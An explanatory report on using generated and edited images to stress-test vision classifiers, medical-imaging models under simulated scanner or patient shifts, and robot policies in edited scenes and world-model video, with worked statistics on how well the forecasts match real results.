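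Running several predictors on the same images helps to detect faulty images. Of 400 images of the orange minivan, an older network called VGG16 labeled 25% "snowplow", while ConvNeXt-B did so for only 1%. If the images had really shown snowplows, ConvNeXt-B would probably have labeled them that way too. However, this comparison can't reveal an image flaw that affects only some predictors. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* reports that training an age classifier on the edited faces raised the share of its answers that survived 100 steps of the search from 9% to 96%, but raised its accuracy on real photographs only from 86.1% to 86.3%. Perhaps such faces are rare in ordinary photographs, or perhaps the classifier had mostly learned to handle the quirks of generated faces.

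Real photographs of the suspected condition are better evidence. Metzen and colleagues picked 16 real pictures that matched the description of the orange minivan. VGG16 classified 8 of them as snowplows, which supports the search's finding. But ConvNeXt-B classified 6 of them as snowplows, although it had made that error on only 1% of generated images. The search had found a real weakness, but it gave a poor estimate of how often it affected each classifier.

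Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, build the check against real photographs into the search. They test vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, by looking for images in which a model reports an object that isn't there. A diffusion model generates an image, and the search adjusts its input to minimise

−log p_VLM("Yes") − log(1 − p_det),

where p_VLM is the tested model's probability of answering "Yes" when asked if it can see the object, and p_det is a separate object detector's confidence that the object is present. Without the second term, the search could succeed simply by drawing the object.

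The generated images then serve only as search queries. For each one, the method retrieves similar real photographs from a collection of billions and keeps those for which the model outputs "Yes" but the detector does not find the object. It then looks for more pictures like them, so that a single odd photograph doesn't count as a systematic failure. Across 380 kinds of object and three models, the method found more than 950,000 such photographs in over 19,000 groups. For example, one model output "Yes" for leopards in pictures of beads, and another did so for dams in pictures of cartoon frogs.

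For one of the models, people checked 3,800 of the photographs and found the object in 5.2% of them, with another 7.8% unclear, so most of the apparent errors were real errors by the tested model. The photographs also caused errors in other models, at rates from 11% on average for Llama 3.2-VL to 60% for one of the older models. The method needs many real images that already show the condition, and a hospital won't have these for a scanner it hasn't yet installed.

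## Simulating a new scanner or patient group in medical images

Google's breast-screening model recalled 10.9% of women for further checks when a Hologic Selenia Dimensions machine took their mammograms, but only 6.3% when an older Hologic machine, the Lorad Selenia, did. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found this difference in a study of almost 116,000 British women, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. The two machines imaged different women, so it is hard to know how much of the difference the scanner caused. Measuring the scanner's effect directly would require X-raying each woman on both machines on the same day, which hospitals don't do just to test software. A substitute is a counterfactual image, which is a woman's real mammogram altered to look as if the other machine had taken it.

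### From a real scan to a counterfactual one

Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, set out the method that most of this work follows. It starts with a *causal graph*, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. For a chest X-ray, arrows might run to the image from the scanner type and from the patient's sex. These direct causes are the image's *parents*, written pa. Everything else that affects the image, such as the shape of the patient's ribs, goes into a noise variable u, so that

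x = f(pa, u),

where x is the image. In a *deep structural causal model*, neural networks learn f from data. Making a counterfactual image then takes three steps:

1. Infer u from the real scan and its recorded parents (*abduction*).
2. Replace one parent, for example by changing the scanner from Philips to another make (*action*).
3. Compute f again with the new parent and the same u (*prediction*).

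When f is a variational autoencoder, u has two parts. The encoder infers a latent code z, which holds most of the patient's anatomy. The decoder turns z and the parents into an expected brightness μ and a spread σ for every pixel, and the second part, ε, records how far the real pixel was from the expected one:

ε = (x − μ(z, pa)) / σ(z, pa).

The counterfactual image uses the same z and ε with the new parents pa′:

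x′ = μ(z, pa′) + σ(z, pa′) · ε.

If σ is constant, this simplifies to x′ = x + μ(z, pa′) − μ(z, pa), which is the real scan plus the decoder's predicted change from the old scanner to the new one. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.60, and the decoder predicts 0.55 for the old scanner and 0.47 for the new one. The altered pixel is then 0.60 − 0.08 = 0.52. Using the decoder's 0.47 directly would lose the fine detail missing from the latent code, and the image would look blurred.

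In *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023), De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues replaced the autoencoder's single latent code with several layers of codes, which made detailed medical images possible. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) found that this *hierarchical* autoencoder outperformed plain autoencoders and adversarial networks on most datasets and measures. Stammel and colleagues chose it for their stress tests partly for that reason.

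### What the causal graph leaves out

Stammel and colleagues' graph for chest X-rays has only two arrows, from scanner to image and from recorded sex to image, so scanner and sex don't affect each other. Their graph for mammograms has one arrow, from scanner to image. Neither graph includes age or disease. Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning*, trained a closely related generator on the same two image collections. They explain that anything missing from the graph ends up in the noise variable, which the method carries over unchanged. The generator can therefore preserve a patient's disease without disease labels.

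Simulating a new scanner may not work if the generator isn't given a factor that is related to the scanner. In Stammel and colleagues' chest X-ray test data, 6.1% of the Philips images show pneumonia, compared with 2.0% of those from the other manufacturer, IDC. A generator that isn't given diagnoses could learn that Philips images have slightly cloudier lungs, and add some cloudiness when it converts an IDC image. The image would still be labeled "no pneumonia", so a classifier that detected pneumonia in it would be unfairly marked wrong. The size of this effect is unknown, and the researchers leave a review of the images by radiologists to future work.

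One remedy is to put the disease in the graph. *Pixel-level Counterfactual Contrastive Learning for Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) makes pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, a third parent of the image. The generator can then learn the effects of scanner and disease separately, but its training images must be labelled for effusion. Researchers also have to decide whether the parents affect each other. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, try a graph with an arrow from effusion to the patient's position, because people with severe effusion are less mobile and more often have their X-ray taken lying down. With that arrow, adding an effusion can also change the position. They also point out that these methods assume no hidden factor affects both a parent and the image. That assumption is probably false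 in real hospitals, and it can't be tested from the images and records alone.

Even a correct graph doesn't determine a unique counterfactual. Suppose lung density varies symmetrically around the same average on two scanners. A generator could leave each patient's density alone when it changes the scanner, or it could swap dense lungs for equally unusual thin ones. Both generators would produce a realistic collection of images for the new scanner, but only the first would show the same patients. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, acknowledge this problem in general terms and propose three checks that need no real counterfactuals:

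- *Composition*: changing nothing should return the original image.
- *Reversibility*: changing the scanner and then changing it back should also return the original.
- *Effectiveness*: a separate classifier should recognise the new scanner in the altered image.

These three checks can reveal a bad generator, but passing them doesn't prove that a generator is good, because the one that swaps dense and thin lungs would pass all three.

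Checking altered images with classifiers does expose some flaws. In Roschewitz and colleagues' 2024 study, a scanner classifier labelled 94% of the altered chest X-rays as coming from the new scanner, but only 77% of the altered mammograms. The figure was also 77% for changes of recorded sex. Other attributes can change by accident. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports that a standard way of strengthening an edit to a chest X-ray finding also shifted the patient's apparent race and sex. When Xing and colleagues changed recorded sex with a hierarchical autoencoder, a classifier's effusion label matched the patient's original status in only 66.5% of the images, compared with 81% to 89% for three other kinds of generator.

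### Matching generated scans with real ones

Stammel and colleagues measured how classifiers' performance changed on counterfactual images simulating a new scanner or patient group, and on real images from that scanner or group. For chest X-rays, the classifiers detected pneumonia in images from PadChest, a Spanish collection. In one experiment, the researchers trained them on images from one scanner manufacturer, Philips or IDC, and tested them on images from the other. In another, they trained them on patients of one recorded sex and tested them on the other. In a third, they changed both at once, such as by training on Philips images of men and testing on IDC images of women.

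The mammogram experiments used EMBED, an American collection of over 290,000 images, and the task was to classify breast density into four categories. The classifiers were trained only on images from the Selenia Dimensions machine and tested on images from three others: the Senograph 2000D, the Lorad Selenia and the Clearview CSm.

The researchers trained ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 (another convolutional network) and a vision transformer from three random seeds each, because models with the same architecture can fail differently. This gave nine classifiers for each training group.

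The researchers randomly dropped real chest X-rays from the new group until it had the same mix of pneumonia and age bands as the original test set. For mammograms, they matched the four density categories but not age. Each counterfactual set had the same number of images and mix of labels as its real counterpart.

Matching matters especially for the chest X-ray score, *average precision*. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have pneumonia, and the score averages it as the tester lowers the threshold to catch more true cases. A classifier that guesses at random scores roughly the disease rate, so moving from a group with 6% pneumonia to one with 2% would lower the score even if the images looked identical. The mammogram score was AUROC, averaged over the four categories.

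As a baseline, the researchers altered the original test images in five simple ways: gamma correction (a nonlinear brightness change), contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur. They applied each change at one fixed strength, greater than developers normally use in training. A different strength might have worked better, but a tester without real images from the new scanner could not tune it.

### Two clusters and a high correlation

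The table compares the simulated change in performance with the real one. The last column gives the share of cases in which the simulation correctly predicted whether the classifier would get better or worse.

| Shift | Results compared | Pearson, generated images | Pearson, best simple change | Kendall's τ, generated images | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, scanner | 18 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 100% |
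| Chest X-ray, recorded sex | 18 | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 0.70 | 83% |
| Chest X-ray, both | 36 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 100% |
| Mammogram, scanner | 27 | 0.69 | lower | 0.53 | 96% |

The generated images were clearly better than the simple changes on every row. But the correlation of 0.93 for chest X-ray scanners makes the test look more precise than it was. Classifiers trained on IDC images got worse on Philips images, while those trained on Philips images got better on IDC images. The 18 results therefore form a cluster of losses and a cluster of gains, and two well-separated clusters give a high Pearson correlation almost regardless of the order within each.

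The simulation predicted which change of scanner would do harm, but Kendall's τ implies that it was no better than chance at predicting which classifiers that change would harm most. The 18 results make 153 pairs, 81 of which compare a Philips result with an IDC result. If every classifier followed the pattern above, the simulation put all 81 in the right order, since it got every direction right. A τ of 0.49 means that correctly ordered pairs outnumbered wrongly ordered ones by about 75 overall. So among the other 72 pairs, which compare classifiers facing the same change of scanner, about 33 were right and 39 wrong.

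The results are also not independent. The nine real scores on Philips images all come from the same 6,179 images, only 121 of which show pneumonia. If those 121 cases were unusually difficult, all nine scores would fall. The nine simulated scores also come from one generator and one set of altered images. The experiment has 18 results but only two changes of scanner, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly. The combined shifts provide four changes, and the mammograms provide three. Stammel and colleagues report no p-values for this reason.

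The next table compares the mean absolute error of the simulated changes, in hundredths of the score, with the lowest error from any of the five simple changes.

| Tested on | Generated images | Best simple change |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays of men | 1.3 | 1.8 (brightness) |
| Chest X-rays of women | 1.1 | 1.7 (gamma) |
| IDC chest X-rays | 3.2 | 3.1 (blur) |
| Philips chest X-rays | 1.7 | 4.1 (sharpness) |
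| Senograph 2000D mammograms | 3.1 | 3.3 (gamma) |
| Lorad Selenia mammograms | 0.7 | 0.4 (contrast, sharpness or blur) |
| Clearview CSm mammograms | 0.3 | 1.3 (gamma) |

This comparison favours the simple changes, because a tester wouldn't know beforehand which one would work best. Blur was the best for IDC images but was off by 4.5 on Philips images. Across all eight chest X-ray comparisons, including the four combined shifts, the generated images were off by 1.6 on average, while the best single alternative, gamma correction, was off by 3.6.

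For recorded sex, the real changes were smaller and harder to predict, and the simulation predicted the wrong direction for 3 of the 18 results. Stammel and colleagues caution that the generator changes whatever differs between images of men and women in its training data, which can include how staff took the X-ray as well as anatomy.

For mammograms, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 26 of 27 cases but underestimated the losses, especially on the Senograph 2000D, where it was barely more accurate than gamma correction. One likely reason is that the generator didn't change the images enough. About 90% of EMBED comes from the Selenia Dimensions, so the generator had relatively few examples from other machines. In the related generator, the scanner classifier didn't identify nearly a quarter of the altered mammograms as coming from the target scanner. On the Lorad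 Selenia, all five simple changes predicted the loss more accurately than the generated images did. The simple changes hardly affected the classifiers' scores, so the real loss on that machine must have been small, and a test that always predicts no change would also look accurate there.

Average precision and AUROC also depend only on how a classifier ranks patients, whereas a hospital recalls everyone above a fixed threshold. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's model at two London screening services without letting it affect care, its AUROC was 0.98, as in the older data. But with the initial threshold it recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, more than the team wanted, so they had to reset the threshold. A simulation that reported only a steady AUROC would not have revealed this problem. The tester could also count recalls on the counterfactual images, but Stammel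 and colleagues don't report doing so.

### The generator needs images from the new scanner

These results depend on Stammel and colleagues having trained their generators on images from every scanner and patient group in the experiments, including those that were supposed to be new to the classifiers. They trained the generators without diagnoses or density labels, and without any images of the test patients.

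The method therefore doesn't require labelled or matched images from the new scanner. A hospital could train the generator on unlabelled images from that scanner and then alter its own labelled scans, so it would need no confirmed pneumonia cases from the new machine. For a rare disease, this could avoid years of collecting cases. But the method can't simulate a scanner that nobody has images from, because the generator can only reproduce scanner types in its training data. The good results for Philips and IDC also don't show how a classifier would do on a third make. A hospital waiting for its first machine of a given model would have to borrow images from another hospital that already has one.

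Adapting an existing generator to a new collection of images may not take many new images. Xing and colleagues took a generator trained on one large chest X-ray collection, CheXpert, and adapted it to another, NIH-14. With 5% of the new collection, the adapted generator correctly changed the direction of the X-ray beam (front-to-back or back-to-front) in 99.3% of images. The rate was 99.8% when they used the whole collection, and 68.4% for a generator trained from scratch on the same 5%. Beam direction is easy to see in an X-ray, though, and a subtle difference between scanners might take more images to learn.

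In the same study, when the researchers adapted the generator but not its encoder and decoder, it distorted the area around the lungs even when they asked it to change nothing. That distortion alone could make a classifier fail. On a scale of visual difference where 0 means identical, the rebuilt scans were 0.092 from the originals, compared with 0.015 after the researchers adapted the encoder and decoder too.

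Unlabelled images from the new scanner can also be used to forecast accuracy without a generator, and methods that do this would be a tougher comparison than blur or contrast. One such method is average thresholded confidence, which van Breugel and colleagues compared with theirs, among others, on cancer records. Stammel and colleagues didn't include such a method, so it isn't known whether their generator uses the new scanner's images better than a simpler forecast would.

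Such images can also help to correct a classifier directly. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, adjusted a breast-cancer model's scores on a new scanner until they had the same distribution as on the old one. About 250 unlabelled cases were enough. On one scanner, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test, rose from 0.295 to 0.651. On two others it hardly changed, but the correction largely restored the intended balance between missed cancers and false alarms. The method assumes that the patients are similar. If the new scanner's patients had more cancer, matching their scores to the old distribution would hide some of it.

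### Removing the disease and keeping the hospital

The main experiment in *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) removes the disease and preserves every sign of where the scan came from, rather than changing the scanner and preserving the disease. The editor is a diffusion model trained on 487,680 chest X-rays with their reports or lists of findings. The tester supplies a written description and up to two masks, which mark the region to edit and the region to keep.

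The method first adds noise to the scan in a way that lets the model rebuild the original. It then removes the noise step by step. Inside the edit region, the predicted noise is

ε = ε_plain + w(ε_text − ε_plain),

where ε_text is the model's prediction given the description, ε_plain is its prediction without one, and w = 15 makes the description count heavily. Outside the region, the model uses ε_plain alone, so it can smooth the join without following the description. After each step, the method restores the original content of the keep region.

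The experiment tested a Covid-19 classifier trained on data in which all the scans with Covid-19 came from one source and all those without it came from another, so the classifier could succeed by recognising the source. Its accuracy was 99.1% on test scans divided between sources in the same way. The researchers then marked the diseased areas in Covid-19 scans and replaced those areas using the description "No acute cardiopulmonary process", which is how radiologists report a normal chest X-ray. On the resulting 2,774 scans, accuracy was 5.5%. The classifier still labelled almost all of them as Covid-19, apparently because of features such as the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

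A poor edit that left traces of the disease would also produce this result. To check, the researchers trained a second classifier on scans with and without Covid-19 from the same source, so that recognising the source wouldn't help. It scored 74.4% on the flawed test and 76.0% on the edited scans, so the edits must have removed most of what this classifier uses to detect Covid-19. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the correct answer for every edited scan is "no Covid-19", while the other test includes scans with and without the disease. But the gap between 5.5% and 76.0% is too large for that to explain.

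Masks are particularly useful when a disease and its treatment usually appear together. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, and only 1% of the images in one collection showed a drain without a collapsed lung. Pérez-García and colleagues tried to remove the collapsed lung with LANCE, the caption-based editor from the tests on photographs, but it also removed the drain. RadEdit kept the drain when a mask covered it, and produced 628 test images showing a drain without a collapsed lung, compared with only 16 in the real test set. A classifier with 93.3% accuracy on the ordinary test scored 17.9% on the edited images. Another classifier, which had also learned to outline collapsed lungs and drains, fell only from 93.7% to 81.7%.

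RadEdit can edit scans from collections it wasn't trained on, and it doesn't need to learn a new scanner's appearance because it preserves the appearance already in the scan. This makes it good at revealing whether a classifier relies on the wrong clue, but much less suitable for simulating a scanner that changes the whole image. It also needs someone to draw the masks. Unlike Stammel and colleagues, the researchers didn't compare the size of the drop in accuracy with results on matched real scans, and they warn that the drop may not reflect real-world performance if the edits are poor.

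Researchers can use a causal generator to look for the same kind of false clue without masks. Xing and colleagues trained ten effusion classifiers on data with increasingly strong links between effusion and the direction of the X-ray beam. They then changed only the direction in each test image and counted how often the classifier changed its answer. The share of changed answers rose from a baseline of 11% with no link to 47% with the strongest link, while AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84.

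Text-based editing without masks is easier to use but harder to interpret. In *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025), two radiology readers judged 93% of 800 edited chest X-rays realistic, although the set contained no real scans for comparison. An enlarged heart that nobody had requested appeared in 92% of the images with added fluid in the lungs, where it makes medical sense, but also in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other conditions. When the researchers added single diseases to normal scans, four diagnostic models also gave higher probabilities for diseases that hadn't been added. The researchers interpret this as reliance on false clues, but if the edit enlarged the heart, a model that reported an enlarged heart was right.

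Realism scores are a weak safeguard against such errors. *Beyond Fidelity* (Kahaki, Webber and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the US Food and Drug Administration, warns that a synthetic scan can score well on realism and still contain impossible anatomy. The paper's free toolkit also reports the share of images that break at least one anatomical rule, such as a limit on the shape of a cell nucleus. Such a rule would catch an impossible skull but not an enlarged heart the tester didn't ask for, because real patients have enlarged hearts too. To catch the enlarged heart, the tester has to compare each edited scan with its original.

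## Forecasting robot failures from edited images and generated video

Accuracy on single images is a poor guide to whether a robot will finish its task, because the robot's actions change the images its policy receives next. If the robot reaches too far to the left, its next camera image shows the gripper in the wrong place, perhaps beside an object it has just knocked over, and the policy has to choose its next action from that image. A chest X-ray classifier doesn't have this problem, because mislabeling one X-ray doesn't change the next.

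Small errors can also compound. Suppose a task requires 30 correct decisions in a row. A policy that gets each decision right 98% of the time will finish 0.98^30, or about 55%, of its attempts. If dimmer light lowers that rate to 96%, it will finish only about 29%. Real policies don't follow this calculation exactly. Many can recover from a bad movement by trying again, but the movement can also lead to a scene unlike anything in the training data, where further mistakes are more likely.

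To test a robot policy in dim light, a tester can edit only the first image of a run and estimate from it how likely the run is to fail, or have a world model generate each new image as the policy acts. Darkening every frame in a recording of a successful run doesn't work, because the frames show the results of actions the robot took in good light. Once the policy acts differently in the darkened version, the remaining frames no longer show what its actions would lead to.

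### Editing the first image

Majumdar and colleagues, whose grasping robot failed when the height of its table changed, work from the first image. They call their method RoboART, short for "robotics automated red teaming". Red teaming means deliberately looking for a system's weaknesses.

Their robot arm has a gripper, a camera above the table and another on its wrist. A motion planner collected more than 3,000 example grasps of blocks, soft toys, small cans and artificial fruit, always on a pink mat under the same lights. The researchers used these examples to train two *diffusion policies*, which start with random movements and remove the noise in steps, much as an image generator does with pixels. The plain policy outputs detailed joint movements throughout. While the arm is far from the object, the hybrid policy outputs only a single point to move to, and a conventional planner works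 out the route. Close up, the hybrid policy switches to detailed movements. Each policy succeeded in about 65% of 30 trials in nominal conditions.

The researchers chose twelve changes: red, green or blue lighting; a red, green or blue mat; a black bin, a white bin, a laptop or a candle among the objects; a person close to the table; and a different table height. For each change, they gave Imagen 3, Google's image editor, a written instruction and the opening camera images of runs held out of training. Most of each instruction lists what should stay the same, such as the positions of the objects and the composition.

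Some changes are hard to request in words. For table height, the editor recoloured the mat and the researchers then zoomed the table area of the image, so the edit may mix the effects of height and colour. The edited scenes also differed from the real ones used to check them, because the real bins, laptop and candle partly hid some of the other objects, while the editor was instructed not to cover anything on the mat.

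The editor makes four versions of each image. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model, receives the original, the four versions and a shortened instruction. It either picks the best version or rejects all four, in which case the method drops that image from the test. The researchers shortened the instruction because the model rejected many acceptable edits when it had the full one. An overly strict check could bias the forecast in the same way as the CLIP filter that discarded difficult pictures of snow.

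### From distance to predicted success

RoboART measures how unfamiliar the opening image is to the policy. It does not count wrong answers the way a classifier test would, because an opening image has no single correct action to compare with, since a robot can often grasp the same object in several ways.

Before it chooses an action, the policy's network turns its camera images and other inputs into an embedding, a list of numbers. If φ(o) is the embedding of observation o, the *cosine distance* between two observations is

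d(o, o′) = 1 − φ(o) · φ(o′) / (‖φ(o)‖ ‖φ(o′)‖).

The distance between two embeddings is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge. The anomaly score of an edited image is its average distance to the k nearest nominal images from the training runs.

The distance depends on the policy's own embedding, so two policies can get different forecasts from the same edited images. Adding a person beside the table changes thousands of pixels, but it may barely change the embedding if the policy has learned to ignore everything beyond the mat. A slight zoom is less noticeable to a human viewer, but it can change the embedding a lot.

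The method then needs a threshold above which an image counts as an anomaly. Majumdar and colleagues set it so that the share of nominal images above the threshold matches the policy's nominal failure rate. Given n validation images that the policy didn't train on and a nominal success rate R, the threshold is the score in position

⌈(n + 1)R⌉

when the n scores are in order from smallest to largest (the brackets mean rounding up). With 99 validation images and a success rate of 65%, this is (99 + 1) × 0.65 = 65, so the threshold is the 65th smallest score, with 34 scores above it. Suppose the tester then scores 100 images edited to show blue lighting, and 70 of them exceed the threshold. The predicted success rate under blue lighting is 100% − 70%, or 30%.

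The formula comes from *conformal prediction*, a family of techniques for setting thresholds with a statistical guarantee. Here, a new nominal image is guaranteed to have at most a 35% chance of exceeding the threshold, as long as it comes from the same distribution as the validation images. The method flags about 35% of nominal images by design, to match the policy's 35% failure rate in nominal conditions, but the flagged images needn't be the ones that lead to failures. Only real trials can establish whether the share of flagged images tracks the failure rate in new conditions.

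### Twelve conditions on a real robot

Majumdar and colleagues ran both policies at least 20 times in each of the twelve conditions, for a total of more than 500 real trials. They also tested the anomaly detector without the image editor by running it on real opening images from those trials.

| | Hybrid policy | Plain diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, edited images | 0.8 | 0.7 |
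| Mean absolute error, edited images | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Rank correlation, real images | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Mean absolute error, real images | 0.20 | 0.21 |

RoboART correctly predicted from edited images that a new table height would greatly harm the hybrid policy, that coloured lights and mats would harm it moderately, and that extra objects or a person would make little difference. It also correctly predicted that blue lighting and a new table height would harm the plain policy more than the hybrid one.

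The absolute forecasts were much better for the hybrid policy, with an error of 10 percentage points compared with 19 for the other policy. With only 20 trials per condition, even perfect forecasts could differ from the measured success rates by about 9 points on average. Majumdar and colleagues describe both errors as roughly within the noise, but the 19-point error is about twice what noise would produce.

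The forecasts also depended on the number of neighbours k and the number of nominal images used for comparison. Across the tested combinations of these settings, the rank correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 for the hybrid policy and from 0.17 to 0.75 for the plain one. The results in the table come from some of the best combinations. A tester with no real trials in the changed conditions couldn't tell which combinations were best, and might pick a worse one.

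Real images did not consistently give better forecasts than edited ones, as would be expected if the editor were the main source of error. They improved the ranking for the plain policy but worsened it for the hybrid policy, whose mean error doubled. One reason is that the researchers had only about 20 real images per condition, compared with 100 edited ones. But noise in the forecasts and measured success rates would explain an average error of at most about 13 points, not 20, so the anomaly rate must also be an imperfect predictor of failure. The hybrid policy's small error with edited images may therefore be partly luck, with mistakes in the edits partly cancelling the detector's mistakes.

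The researchers also adjusted the detector's threshold for the plain policy on real images, because the usual threshold flagged most images in the changed conditions. They calculated it as if the nominal success rate were 80% instead of 65%, which raised it from the 47th to the 57th smallest of the 70 validation scores. They suggest that 70 images may be too few for this policy, whose embedding has over 260,000 numbers compared with 512 for the hybrid policy. A tester without real results from the changed conditions would have had less reason to make this adjustment.

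### Collecting data where the forecast is worst

A forecast can help choose training data even if its percentages are wrong. Majumdar and colleagues spent about an hour collecting roughly 100 more example grasps in each of the three conditions with the lowest predicted success for the hybrid policy (blue lighting, a changed table height and a blue mat). They then trained the policy further on a mix of 80% old data and 20% new.

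Success rates in those three conditions rose two- to sevenfold. They also rose two- to fivefold under the other lighting and mat colours, for which the researchers had collected no new examples, and improved somewhat in nominal conditions. Large multiples are easier to achieve from a low starting rate, since a policy that succeeds 10% of the time needs to reach only 70% for a sevenfold gain.

The experiment shows that the new examples helped, but not how much the forecast contributed. Measuring that would require training a second policy on the same number of examples from randomly chosen conditions. Because the gains extended to other colours, random choices might also have worked fairly well, although they could easily have missed the change in table height.

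### Running the policy inside a generated video

RoboART covers only the first image of a run, so it can't show a robot grasping an object and then dropping it. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) generate video of the whole run in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. Their world model is Veo 2, Google's video generator, further trained on recordings of robots doing many different tasks. Given the current camera images and a sequence of robot poses, it generates the frames that should follow as the robot moves through those poses.

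The robot has two arms and four cameras: one above, one at the side and one on each wrist. If the world model generated each camera's view separately, a cup might be in the gripper in one view and still on the table in another. The world model therefore generates all four views together, tiled into one picture.

To test a policy in a changed scene, they go through five steps:

1. An image editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, changes a real photograph from the overhead camera, for example by adding a pink brush. The tester changes the robot's instruction to match, so that it has to put the brush in a bowl instead of a banana.
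2. Another version of Veo 2 generates the other three camera views from the edited one.
3. The policy receives the four views and the instruction, and outputs a second of movement.
4. The world model generates the frames that should follow, and the policy chooses its next movements from those frames. This repeats until the run has lasted eight seconds.
5. A person watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure.

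RoboART edits the overhead and wrist images separately, so the same bin can have a different shape in each. Generating the extra views from the edited photograph addresses this weakness.

As with tables and photographs, a sensible first check is to run the simulation with no change. Choromanski and colleagues tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. They used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, with some instructions misspelled or in another language, and started each simulated run from the same scene as a real one. The simulation ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear relation to the real ones but were too low.

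### Mean maximum rank violation

The researchers measured rank agreement with *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV, which takes account of how much each ranking mistake matters. Let a_i be the actual success rate of policy i. For any two policies i and j, the violation is

V(i, j) = |a_i − a_j| if the simulation puts them in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise.

MMRV takes the largest violation involving each policy and averages these over the n policies:

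MMRV = (1/n) Σ_i max_j V(i, j).

It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Here are three invented policies and two simulations that each swap one pair:

| | Actual success rate | Simulation that swaps A and B | Simulation that swaps B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Policy B | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Policy C | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Kendall's τ | | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| MMRV | | 0.01 | 0.25 |

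Choosing B over A lowers real success by only 2 points, while choosing C over B lowers it by 38. MMRV reflects this difference, but Kendall's τ penalizes both mistakes equally.

The rosy simulation from the first section would have a perfect MMRV of 0. MMRV can also be low when the policies' real success rates are close together. If every policy really succeeds between 5% and 15% of the time, MMRV can't exceed 0.10, even if the simulation ranks the policies in reverse order.

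### Four kinds of change

Choromanski and colleagues then used the edited scenes to simulate four kinds of change: a red, green or blue cloth as the background; a small soft toy on the table; a large soft toy; and an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up or move, such as a teacup or a toy jeep. They recreated the edited scenes with real props as closely as they could, and tested five policies on both the edited and the real versions. The study included more than 1,600 real trials, counting those in the unchanged scenes.

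For the policy that did best in nominal conditions, the simulation predicted that soft toys would lower the success rate least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, and MMRV was 0.06. Because MMRV is above zero, the simulation must have ranked at least two conditions in the wrong order. If it swapped only one pair among the four kinds of change, the real success rates for that pair differed by about 12 percentage points.

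A correlation of 0.86 is weaker evidence when it comes from only four conditions. If the predictions were unrelated to reality, four pairs of normally distributed values would still have a 7% chance of producing a correlation that high. As further evidence, predicted success rates correlated with real ones across the five policies within each kind of change, most strongly for backgrounds and soft toys. The policies were hard to tell apart with unfamiliar objects because all five did badly.

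The predicted success rates were again too low. Choromanski and colleagues say the world model has difficulty simulating contact, especially with small objects, and they show a video in which a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is touching another. If a generated object vanishes or slips out of a secure grasp, the person scoring the video will probably record a failure that the policy didn't cause. Underestimating success is less dangerous than overestimating it, but it could lead a company to reject a policy that works. A few real trials can help correct the average, but the simulation may still predict failure in the wrong runs.

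The videos also show how a policy fails. When the researchers watched the best policy's runs with unfamiliar objects, they found that it often went for a more familiar object instead. For example, when told to put the pink brush in the bowl, it reached for the banana. RoboART might have predicted a low success rate for the brush, but it wouldn't have shown this mistake. An engineer who knows about it can collect examples in which the robot has to choose an unfamiliar object over a familiar one.

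### Unsafe actions

Generated video is particularly useful where a real test could injure someone. Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes that contain a hazard and paired each with an instruction that is safe or unsafe depending on how the robot carries it out. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to select scenes in which the danger was clear only from the picture and instruction together, and in which there was some ambiguity, such as two bottles when the instruction mentions only "the bottle".

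The researchers looked for cases in which the danger depends on how the robot moves. They left out plainly dangerous instructions, such as pouring bleach onto an electronic device, because a separate safety filter can block those without running the policy. In one simulation, a person's hand was near a red block, and the robot was told to grab the block quickly. It touched the hand as it moved towards the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it, which could break the screen. When the researchers set up both scenes with real props, the real robot made the same mistakes.

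These examples show that a world model can reveal a real hazard before anyone is exposed to it. The study doesn't report how often the model raises false alarms or misses hazards. A policy that behaves safely in generated video may therefore still be unsafe.

### Longer runs and automatic scoring

Having people watch every video limits how many policies a laboratory can test. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model to score videos of simulated 30-second runs. They tested eight publicly available policies, starting the simulations from the opening images of real runs on RoboArena, which ranks robot policies based on real trials at many sites. The simulated scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena's scores.

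Long videos are difficult because the world model generates each frame from its own earlier frames, so small errors build up. Ordinary training uses only real earlier frames, so it doesn't train the model to handle its own errors. But if the model trains only on earlier frames it generated itself, the recorded action may no longer fit the scene. For example, a recording might show the gripper closing on a cup that has drifted elsewhere in the generated version, and the model could then learn to ignore actions. Jeon and colleagues therefore use partly generated earlier frames for some of the training and real ones with added noise for the rest.

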